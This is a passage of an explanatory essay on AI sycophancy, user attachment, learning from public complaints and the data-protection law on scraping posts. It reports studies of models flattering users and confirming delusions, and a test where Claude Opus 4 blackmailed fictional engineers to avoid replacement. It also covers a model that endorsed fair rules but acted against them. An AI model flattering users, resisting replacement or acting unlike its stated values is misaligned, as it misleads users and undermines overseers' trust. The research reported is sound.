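In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested flattery on people. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

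Cheng, Lee and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do or was much less likely to. People who used the more endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. They rated its answers 9% higher in quality, according to the team's 2025 preprint of the same title.

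In a related experiment, these judgements depended on whether the answer took the reader's side, while a friendly, human-like style made no significant difference. A developer that responds to complaints about flattery by making the tone less friendly may therefore fail to reduce the harm, and making a model warmer need not make it more sycophantic.

The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether anyone apologised. In the live conversations, nobody knew who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated.

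More flattery does not always win more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of one OpenAI model, three instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or extremely sycophantic, and one given no such instructions. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the version without instructions 59.6% and the extremely sycophantic version 8.7%. About 200 people then discussed political questions with one of the four versions, and about 200 others used one for feedback on emails they had written.

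People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, even though truthfulness was the value people mentioned most in an earlier international survey about AI. But the two flattering versions did no better than the ordinary one. If this holds generally, a developer that follows approval has little reason to add flattery to today's models and will lose approval by removing it. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly, though with only about 50 writers per version, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

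The most reassuring evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

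A more flattering version lost much of this benefit, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that an ordinary chatbot's information outweighs its flattery.

The two sets of results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a franker one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with none. A chatbot can be better than no adviser and still worse than a franker one. People also have more self-respect at stake in a quarrel with a friend than in an investment exercise.

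Ratings from real conversations show which harms users notice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a theory about persecution or scripting every message to a partner. They also did so in conversations where they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or judgement in ways that didn't reflect their own values. Many of those users expressed regret, and one wrote "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted.

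Users can therefore use a thumbs-down to report harm they recognise during the conversation, but they cannot report a delusion they still believe, whether through a rating or a public post. The ratings came only from people who chose to give them, and Sharma and colleagues could not tell how the same users would have rated a better answer. Severe cases were also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000.

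### Grief after an update

People also protest because they have lost something. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, an AI companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing the risk to children. The company responded by removing erotic role play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted the day before now said "let's change the subject". Users described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

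In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 101 users from Replika forums, who felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of any other technology in the survey. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the grief to a break in identity, meaning that users felt their original companion was gone.

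A later study led by De Freitas covered 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after this update and OpenAI's switch to GPT-5. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. About 20% of Replika posts and 15% of ChatGPT posts about losing an attachment also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

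Comparing the same forums before and after the change helps to rule out the possibility that their members were always this unhappy, but new people may have arrived to complain. The words in the posts are not diagnoses, and heavy Reddit users may react more strongly than most. Still, the Replika case shows that a change made to protect children can hurt adults.

### How a model shapes its judges

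Protest is harder to use as evidence when it comes from attachment, because the model helped create that attachment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured this in a randomised trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a model's internal calculations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

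At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. But those who used the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and after a month they were about six points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better. In a separate group, a single conversation had no such effect on interest in seeking AI companionship a month later.

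Kirk and colleagues borrow addiction research's distinction between liking something and wanting it. In 23% of participants, wanting grew while liking fell. Giving 23 people a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one would lead about one more of them to show this pattern. In 45% of participants, both liking and wanting rose.

A model can shape people's opinions as well as their attachments. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes how a model can shape the opinions of even someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence they are given.

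In this 2026 analysis, the chatbot picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis instead of examples typical of the world, and the user treats them as fair evidence.

Suppose an office worker thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague dislikes her. She expects 80% of his emails to be curt if he does and 40% if he doesn't. He doesn't dislike her, but when she asks a chatbot with access to her inbox for ten examples of how he writes to her, it picks eight curt emails and two friendly ones, the mix she would expect if he did. Each curt email doubles the odds that he dislikes her (0.8/0.4), and each friendly one divides them by three (0.2/0.6). The odds become 2⁸/3², or about 28 to 1, so she is now 97% sure he dislikes her and would probably praise the chatbot for its insight. A typical ten, with four curt emails, would have left her about 2% sure.

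This creates a feedback loop. A developer chooses a model partly because users approve of it, those users spend months with it, and their changed tastes and beliefs then affect how they judge the next one. Suppose users' ideal warmth is 5 on some scale, but on first impression they prefer a model one point warmer than their ideal, so the developer releases a 6. Using it moves their ideal halfway towards the model, to 5.5, and in the next trial they prefer a 6.5. Each release is half a point warmer than the last, although users get what they prefer each time. If use did not change their ideal, the warmth would stay at 6.

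The drift would have a limit, since Kirk and colleagues found that moderately relationship-seeking models were the most appealing and the most intense ones put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found relationship-seeking behaviour rising by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, but Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 models and found no steady rise in sycophancy. There is evidence for each step of the loop, but none of these studies followed users through all of it.

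### Discounting a protest

Some people conclude that developers should discount protests by attached users, because such users would object to losing a model whether it was helping or harming them. If they are equally likely to object in both cases, their objections are not evidence of which it was doing, even if there are 20,000 of them.

The argument is weaker than it seems. People become attached to a neighbourhood by living in it, but a council that wanted to demolish a street could not dismiss the residents' objections for that reason. An attachment is more suspect if it depends on a mistake, such as believing that a chatbot's praise is impartial. Naveed and Fain used a test that could expose this mistake, in which a model is given each side's account of the same quarrel and may tell both people they are right. A developer could show attached users such a pair of answers and ask whether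 they still want the model. If they said yes, their preference would be much closer to a considered one.

Someone may be better off without a model in the long run and still be badly hurt when it disappears overnight. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient, but that it leaves them exposed to the company's decisions. This is another reason to give notice before withdrawing a model. Replika's remedy in March 2023 only let people who had joined before February go back to their old companions, and did not restore the feature for newcomers. Companies could also plan for such losses, but *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that no platform had deliberately designed an ending for these relationships.

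The other objection is that overruling users for their own good is paternalism. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI which substitutes its own value judgements for a user's risks disempowering that person, however good its intentions. A company that overrules its users runs the same risk. OpenAI's staff argued about this years before GPT-4o, when Replika was using the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought allowing this use was risky because people were relying on it while vulnerable. Others replied that adults should be free to do as they wanted.

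A company is also poorly placed to protect people when it earns money from them. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and outside experts judged it safer. In October 2025, about two months after GPT-5's release, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman also announced that ChatGPT could be more like a friend again.

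Paternalism is easiest to defend for people who can't form a considered preference. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company may be understating the risk. If a chatbot is confirming someone's delusion, that person's wish to keep the chatbot deserves little weight. Other users' wishes deserve more, so a developer should first try measures aimed at those in danger, such as detecting distress and changing how the model responds to it. These measures work only if the model can recognise who is vulnerable. GPT-5 was better at this than GPT-4o, but Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab that helped test GPT-5, said it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

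## Whether a model can be trained on public reaction

A developer can't train a model directly on a public complaint, even after satisfying itself that the complaint is sincere, that many users share it, and that acting on it would help them. Training requires the user's request and the model's answer, and the post is only a remark about that answer.

### What a post leaves out

A post-training example usually consists of a prompt, the model's answer, and a judgement on that answer. The judgement can be a label of "good" or "bad", or a better answer for the model to imitate. The prompt includes everything the model received as input, such as the system prompt, saved memories and the earlier conversation.

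Suppose someone posts "this thing is useless about medicines now", with no screenshot. The post contains a judgement but not the answer being judged. To build a training example from it, staff would have to make up a question about medicines and see how the model responds. If the model answers well, labelling that answer "bad" would be wrong, and training on the label would teach the model to avoid a good answer. If the model refuses, the poster may still have been complaining about something else, such as long or wrong answers.

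Another user posts an exchange with the model's name and the date. The user asked, "I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" and the model answered that it could not advise on medicines. The user adds that a pharmacist said to avoid ibuprofen because it raises the risk of bleeding, and suggested paracetamol. Staff can turn this post almost directly into a training example. The question is the prompt, the refusal is the worse answer, and staff can base a better answer on the pharmacist's advice once a second pharmacist has checked it. Training then makes the better answer more likely and the refusal less likely.

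Even the detailed post leaves out information that staff need. The user may have talked about self-harm earlier in the conversation, which would make the refusal sensible. The model may answer properly nine times in ten, with people posting only the refusals. If the company has since replaced the model, the new one may never refuse this question, so training it not to would achieve little. Staff also have to decide whether the complaint holds for other people. A nurse may be right that she doesn't need to be told "ask your doctor", but the advice may be appropriate for most other users.

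Staff can fill many of these gaps by rerunning the question on the current model and asking a pharmacist to judge the answers. Most of the example then comes from paid work, with only the question taken from the post.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend measured how the detail in feedback affects a model's ability to repair an answer. They had a model insert errors into good answers, for example by cutting the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. A small model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to repair the answers. It succeeded 49% of the time with no feedback, 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it. Even the least detailed feedback helped, but the model could also see the faulty answer, which a vague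 public post does not provide.

### Two papers that disagree

The closest evidence on training comes from feedback that users give unprompted while chatting with a model, which is recorded along with the conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used two public collections of chats. WildChat came from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS came from a site where people compare models. In the 109 conversations labelled by hand, more than half of what users typed in later turns was feedback, most of it negative. When GPT-4o-mini searched whole conversations for feedback, 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback, and it missed 64% of the messages that were.

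Praise was risky to learn from because in LMSYS it often came from users who were trying to get the model to break its rules and thanked it when it complied. Liu and colleagues therefore focused on complaints. For each request that led to a complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers, one from the request alone and one that also used the original answer and the complaint. A reward model, which is a program trained to score answers roughly as people would, then compared them. On the LMSYS requests, it scored the complaint-based answer higher 48% of the time when its input included the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it did not.

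Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on the new answers, using 20,000 conversations for each version. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, training on the answers based on complaints gave better results than training on those written from scratch in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer, harder requests, it gave worse results in all four, and in one case the score fell from 52 to 32. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users had already said clearly what they wanted, so a model that had learned to guess at unspoken wishes did worse.

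Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the feedback was useful and that the AI judges failed to detect this. Their filter for purely personal complaints classified only 47.9% of the feedback from real conversations as relevant to all users, so a developer that trained on all of it would teach the model many people's personal preferences as general rules. Two models, the large Gemini 3 Flash and the small Qwen3-8B, then revised 1,000 of the original answers. Gemini fixed 70% of the issues without seeing the complaint and 89% with it, while Qwen fixed 26% without it and 53% with it.

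These gains are less certain than they look because the AI judge that decided whether each issue was fixed was given the same complaint as the model doing the revising. An answer that did what the user said could therefore pass even if the user was wrong. When people checked 63 of the judge's decisions on real conversations, their agreement with it had a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the planted errors, where the right answer was known, kappa was 0.81.

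A second AI judge compared the revised answers without seeing the complaint. For the large model, it preferred the answer written without the complaint 55% of the time and the answer written with it 33% of the time. Even in the 215 cases where only the complaint had led to a fix, the judge chose the fixed answer just 34% of the time. The judge often couldn't detect the errors that the large model had missed on its own, and polished style seems to have influenced its choices.

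Both papers therefore found that an AI judge tends to favour an answer written without the user's feedback. Liu and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the feedback was noisy, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues thought the judge lacked information about what the user had asked for. Missing information is a good explanation for the 19%, since that judge was not given the user's request. It is a weaker one for the 48%, because that judge was given the complaint and still found no advantage, although it was scoring the whole answer and not just the corrected part. The papers also used different data, since Liu and colleagues did not remove complaints that were only personal.

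Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but revising an answer after seeing a complaint is much easier than learning something from it that improves the next person's answer. Liu and colleagues trained models and used GPT-4 to grade them, so part of the drop on WildBench may come from GPT-4's bias toward certain styles. Settling this would take people who can check long technical answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried a small human comparison and found it too difficult to do at scale.

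### Learning from the next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to train on a user's reply without asking a judge to grade anything. The model first works out how probable each token of its own answer was, given the conversation so far. It then does so again with the user's next message added to the prompt. For token *i*, the training signal is

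*A*ᵢ = log [ P(token *i*, given the conversation and the next message) / P(token *i*, given the conversation) ]

If the model gives a token a lower probability after reading the user's reaction, the signal is negative and training makes that token rarer. In one example, the user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they had asked for only yes or no. If the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 60% before reading the complaint and 6% after, the signal for the comma is the natural logarithm of 0.06/0.60, or about −2.3.

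Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations brought modest gains. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat test with an AI judge, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its scores on four other measures also improved. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got slightly worse at hard maths and coding questions. The conversations came from a curated set of about 3% of WildChat, chosen because users had shown some reaction. When trained on a random sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B reached only 50.7% on AlpacaEval, and its maths and coding scores fell slightly.

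Training Qwen3-4B only to imitate the answers in the curated set lowered its win rate to 18.9%, partly because older and weaker models had written many of those answers. A developer that gathered screenshots and trained a model on the answers in them would run the same risk.

The method handles irrelevant replies well. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the signal was close to zero. But the method can't distinguish honest reactions from hostile ones, so it wouldn't filter out poisoned feedback. It also needs the full conversation before each reaction, so a public post could replace the user's next message only if it came with the exact exchange it was about.

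### When thanks teaches failure

All of those experiments on real conversations trained a model on a fixed batch of data. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested continual training instead. A very small model, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, did 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulated "lives", some a year long.

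The first tasks were purchases in a simulated online shop. When the judge knew whether each purchase was right, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged itself, its score climbed and then dropped to an average of 27 by day 14.

Kongsilp also tried a separate judge that read only the customer's request and reaction. It failed when the simulated customers became polite. After the model had bought nothing, one customer wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the judge gave the model full marks. Three of the five lives with this judge learned from such messages on the first night. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. Collapsed models had mostly stopped buying anything.

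An improved judge first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. Four of the five lives that used it scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. Clear verdicts were rare, leaving about two lessons a day. By day 60, those four lives' scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, and Kongsilp doesn't know why.

In a second setting, the model worked in customer service, where customers could not see the database that recorded whether their booking had changed. They sincerely thanked it for work it had not done, and 80% of the lessons the judge accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. When the judge knew the truth, it still fell to 13%. With only three lives for each judge, the difference between 4% and 13% may be due to chance.

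The users in these experiments were simulated, and the shopping model mostly learned to complete a purchase, so the exact figures are weak evidence about a commercial chatbot. But the problem with thanks is likely to be general. Someone who praises a chatbot online for doing their tax return won't know whether the return is correct until the tax office replies, while a programmer who posts that the model's code crashed has at least run the code.

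### Reddit votes as preferences

Researchers have trained models on forum votes, one kind of public reaction, for years. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes a dataset of 1.1 million pairs of Reddit threads, in which the thread whose last comment had more upvotes was labelled as better. The later Stanford Human Preferences dataset has 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). Because older comments have had more time to collect votes, the dataset counts a comment as preferred only if it got more votes than the other and had not been visible for longer, as *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains.

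A developer can use such pairs to train a reward model, which gives each text a score *r*. The usual formula turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))

A one-point lead in score means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that comments with more votes usually score higher. The vote margin doesn't matter, so 500 votes against 3 counts the same as 5 against 4, unless the developer leaves out close results.

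The votes measure which of two comments, both written by people, the voters on one forum liked more. That can depend on whether a comment is correct, is funny, or says what the forum already believes. A small share of users also casts most of the votes. Among Reddit users who had made their votes public, the most active 10% cast 86% of them, according to *Cura* (2023), and 74% of all the votes were upvotes.

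In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how well such votes predict what people want from a chatbot. They trained the same model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites, then measured how often it picked the chatbot answer that people had preferred. Training on Reddit gave 55.1%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Quora gave 60.2%, and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with many technical forums, gave 62.8%. Training only on votes from the Stack Exchange mathematics forum worked just as well.

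The team then trained larger models on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting flawed answers, and the larger ones also improved on questions with a right answer. None improved steadily at predicting subjective preferences, which were the subject of the arguments about GPT-4o's warmth. However, training on votes first made later training on ordinary human ratings more effective.

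Votes on posts about AI need even more care, because an upvote can signal disapproval of the model's answer. If a screenshot of an absurd answer gets 10,000 upvotes, readers are enjoying the joke or agreeing with the complaint. Treating those votes as a preference for the answer would train the model to give absurd answers.

### Public talk about AI in later training text

Public reaction can also enter a later model's training data through web text, without anyone choosing to include it. Some researchers worry that a model trained on a lot of text about AI systems behaving badly will behave badly itself when told that it is an AI system.

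Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained the first on ordinary web text and the second on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the third and fourth, they added millions of invented documents to the ordinary text, about 1% of the total, describing AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's. The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two choices, such as whether to build a successor that served its developers' goals or its own.

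The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45% of the time. With discussion of AI removed from the text, the figure was 31%. Adding invented documents about bad behaviour raised the rate from 45% to 51%, while adding ones about good behaviour cut it to 9%. These documents closely followed the test scenarios, so Tice and colleagues also tested the models on scenarios that no document covered. There, the documents about good behaviour cut bad choices from 40% to 6%, but those about bad behaviour made no difference.

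Most of the benefit survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct a habit that the model represents clearly. Bad examples had a more lasting effect when the researchers added them late in training.

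The experiment shows cause and effect, because the models differed only in the text about AI in their training data. But the models were small and much less capable than commercial ones, the team trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting.

Anthropic has given a similar explanation for a fault in a commercial model. In tests before its release in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid replacement. Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic now believes the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes training a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the principles the company wants Claude to follow. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% of tests, and models that started out better behaved than others remained so throughout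 later reinforcement learning. The result shows that such stories can help, but it is weaker evidence that text portraying AI as evil caused the blackmail, because Anthropic describes no model trained without that text.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that such effects can be fragile. They trained models of up to about 110 billion parameters on invented documents about AI dispatchers who assign trading ships. In one version, the dispatchers followed a charter of fair rules, and in another they maximised profit. The models then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the largest model trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit, the figure fell to 13%, though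 the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. They caution that AI companies may use better methods than theirs.

None of these experiments used complaints about a real chatbot, and they used far more text than any protest has produced. If the 61,846 #keep4o posts that Wu collected average 50 tokens, they total about three million. Tice and colleagues added about five billion tokens to their main training text, more than 1,600 times as much. News stories and copies of the posts would add to the protest's total. Most of this text describes a model that is cold, annoying or much missed, and nobody has measured what a later model learns from such descriptions. If the results on the ship dispatchers hold more widely, a few hundred training examples that staff write in response to complaints could change a model more than all the posts in its training data.

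## What developers may collect, and consent

A developer has to copy public posts before counting them, quoting them or training a model on them, and the people who wrote them never agreed to the copying. How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the copy. Take the user who asked a chatbot about ibuprofen and warfarin, got a refusal, and posted the exchange, in this case under a pseudonym.

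### Four uses of one post

An employee who opens a public complaint about the company in a browser and reads it is doing roughly what its author wanted, so the author has little reason to object.

Copying the post into a monitoring database, with the username and date, is a bigger step. EU data-protection law applies to the copy because a pseudonymous account can often be traced to a real person. Many platforms forbid automated copying without permission. The author may also have expected the post to drop out of sight within days, rather than stay in the company's files alongside everything else they have written about the product.

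Quoting a post in a public incident report brings it to readers the author never had in mind. Leaving out the username doesn't help much, since anyone can paste the sentence into a search engine and find the account. The author usually owns the copyright too, although many countries allow short quotations. A report might quote five posts, so staff can easily write to each author and ask for permission.

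Training is the hardest use of a public post to reverse, because deleting the post doesn't remove it from a model already trained on it. The model might also repeat the post to strangers. Developers can't ask every author for consent when a training set contains millions of posts.

### The legitimate-interest test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. The most relevant guidance for public posts is *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), from the EDPB, the board of Europe's national data-protection regulators. The draft, open for comment until 30 October 2026, covers scraping (automatically copying material from websites) to train or fine-tune a model. Parts of it would also apply to scraping that measures consumer sentiment, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Building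 a database of complaints about a chatbot is very similar to measuring consumer sentiment.

Consent is rarely practical, because a developer that scrapes posts has no direct contact with the people who wrote them. The EDPB also says that people do not consent to scraping merely by posting publicly or by using a platform that fails to block scrapers.

Most companies therefore rely on "legitimate interest", which has three conditions. The company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest. It must need the personal data to pursue that interest, with no less intrusive method that would work as well. And the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

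A developer that monitors complaints about its model refusing medication questions would probably meet the first condition. It would meet the second only if it limited the data it kept, since it can count complaints without keeping names. Training on the complaints is harder to justify as necessary, because staff can write their own questions about blood thinners.

The third condition depends partly on what people could reasonably expect to happen to their posts. In the EDPB's example, users can expect developers to train on their posts if the platform is freely accessible, has no ban on scraping and warns them that it may happen. Users can't expect this if the platform blocks scrapers and rules out AI training, and Reddit is much closer to this second case for a developer without a licence. The EDPB also suggests leaving out anything visible only after logging in, which would exclude many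 Facebook groups and probably some posts on X.

The developer must also tell people what it is doing. If it collects 20 years of posts from millions of people it cannot contact, a public notice may be enough. But in another of the EDPB's examples, a developer fine-tunes a model on recent discussions among 5,000 people whose names and email addresses it has, and it must inform each of them. A few thousand complaints from one week fall between these cases. They are recent and few, but most posters use pseudonyms, and the developer may be able to reach them only by replying in public.

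Privacy World (2026) praises the EDPB for admitting that developers may not know what they have collected and that models can't easily unlearn it, but objects that the requirements don't always take these limits into account. The objection is much stronger for a scrape of the whole web than for a complaints database, which staff can search and correct.

### Complaints that mention illness or politics

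Complaints about a chatbot often reveal personal information. A post that says "I take warfarin" contains health information, and a complaint about Grok's politics may reveal the poster's political views. The GDPR prohibits processing either kind unless an exception applies. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public about themselves. It may cover the warfarin post, but it doesn't apply if someone posts about their mother's prescription, because she didn't make that information public herself.

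The EDPB describes another possible route, based on a 2019 court ruling about search engines, for sensitive data that a developer collects by accident despite filters. The developer must delete such data as soon as it finds it and prevent the model from revealing any that remains. This route wouldn't help a developer that searches for posts containing "medication" and "refused", because it would be looking for health information on purpose. The developer could search for complaints about refusals in general and remove the names of drugs and illnesses before storing the posts, but it would lose the details that engineers need to reproduce the fault.

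For the most serious complaints, a reporting form is legally safer than a scraped post because the developer can ask for explicit consent to use health details. The developer can also ask for the full conversation, which Allan Brooks offered OpenAI without being asked.

### What may change in Europe

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to specify that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. Data-protection regulators replied in February 2026 that the change was unnecessary, according to a summary in *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. In April the EU's national governments still opposed it, Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. They accepted a version of it on 21 October.

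*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the governments' text would keep the balancing test and the right to object. Companies could hold sensitive data only if they had collected it incidentally, and would have to delete any they found. If deletion was technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The privacy group noyb is much more pessimistic about the same text, arguing that AI companies' interests would generally prevail, even over those of people who wrote on social media decades ago and never used a chatbot, and that the promised safeguards already exist in the GDPR.

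The dispute matters more for training than for monitoring complaints. A company doing such monitoring would probably rely on legitimate interest already, and a deliberate search for health complaints would still fall outside the exception for incidental data.

The text also covers pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient that can't identify the people behind it. A monitoring firm might therefore strip the usernames from complaints and send the rest to the developer. Exact copies of public posts would usually still count as personal, because the developer could find out who wrote them by searching for the wording.

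None of this is law yet. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. It must then negotiate with the governments.

### Reddit's lawsuits and licences

In the United States, the main dispute is about who controls access to the posts. Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court on 4 June 2025. It alleged that Anthropic's bots had copied users' comments after Reddit asked the company to stop, and that Anthropic had trained Claude on users' personal data without their consent. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic disagreed and said it would defend itself "vigorously".

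Reddit does not own the copyright in what its users write, so it sued Anthropic on other grounds, including breach of its user agreement, interference with its contracts with users, and trespass on its servers. Anthropic argued that these were in substance copyright claims and belonged in federal court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* (2025).

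A federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to the state court on 30 March 2026. In her view, each claim involved something beyond copying. For example, the claim about interference with contracts concerned privacy rights that Reddit had promised its users, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026) explains. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, points out that such an order decides only where a case is heard. Although the judge wrote as if Anthropic had broken the agreement, she was relying on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer.

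Anthropic repeated its copyright argument in the state court on 12 August. The judge seemed receptive to Reddit's point about privacy but did not indicate how he would rule, according to *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (Miller, 2026).

Reddit sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and SerpApi, a scraping firm, for evading technical barriers that protected its content. A federal judge in New York let that part of the case continue but dismissed Reddit's claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment because copyright law displaced them (Mealey's, *Judge*, 2026). The California judge had allowed both kinds of claim against Anthropic, so developers can't yet be sure how far a platform's terms bind them in the United States.

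Developers can pay some platforms for permission to use their users' posts. Reddit has licensed its content to Google and OpenAI, and says these agreements let it protect users' right to delete their posts. X lets its own corporate group train Grok on public posts but forbids outside developers to train large models on material from its data service. OpenAI may therefore be allowed to train on a complaint about ChatGPT posted on Reddit but not on the same complaint posted on X.

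Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) criticises Reddit's suit against Perplexity as a threat to the open web. If platforms can charge for access to public posts, a large developer can pay to learn what people say about its model, while a university team that wants to check the developer's account may not be able to afford access. But a licence does little for the people who wrote the posts, because it is a deal between two companies, and most users agreed to it only by accepting terms that few people read.

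### What people who post expect

Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users for *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018). Most had not known that researchers sometimes use public tweets, and most thought researchers should not do so without permission. But their answers depended on who was doing the research, what it was about and how the results would appear.

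For *Towards an Ethical Framework for Publishing Twitter Data in Social Research* (2017), Matthew Williams, Pete Burnap and Luke Sloan surveyed 564 British users. About 80% expected researchers to ask before publishing their tweets, and about 90% wanted to be anonymous. Respondents worried more about companies or government using their tweets than about university research, which suggests they would worry more about an AI developer than about an academic.

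Neither survey used a random sample, and both predate ChatGPT. Since then, people may have become more used to companies collecting posts, or more hostile to it. The surveys also asked about tweets in general, whereas someone who tags OpenAI in a complaint presumably wants OpenAI to read it. A survey of people who complain about chatbots could ask separately about reading, storing, quoting and training on their posts, and the answers would probably differ a lot.

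### Whether posting in public gives permission

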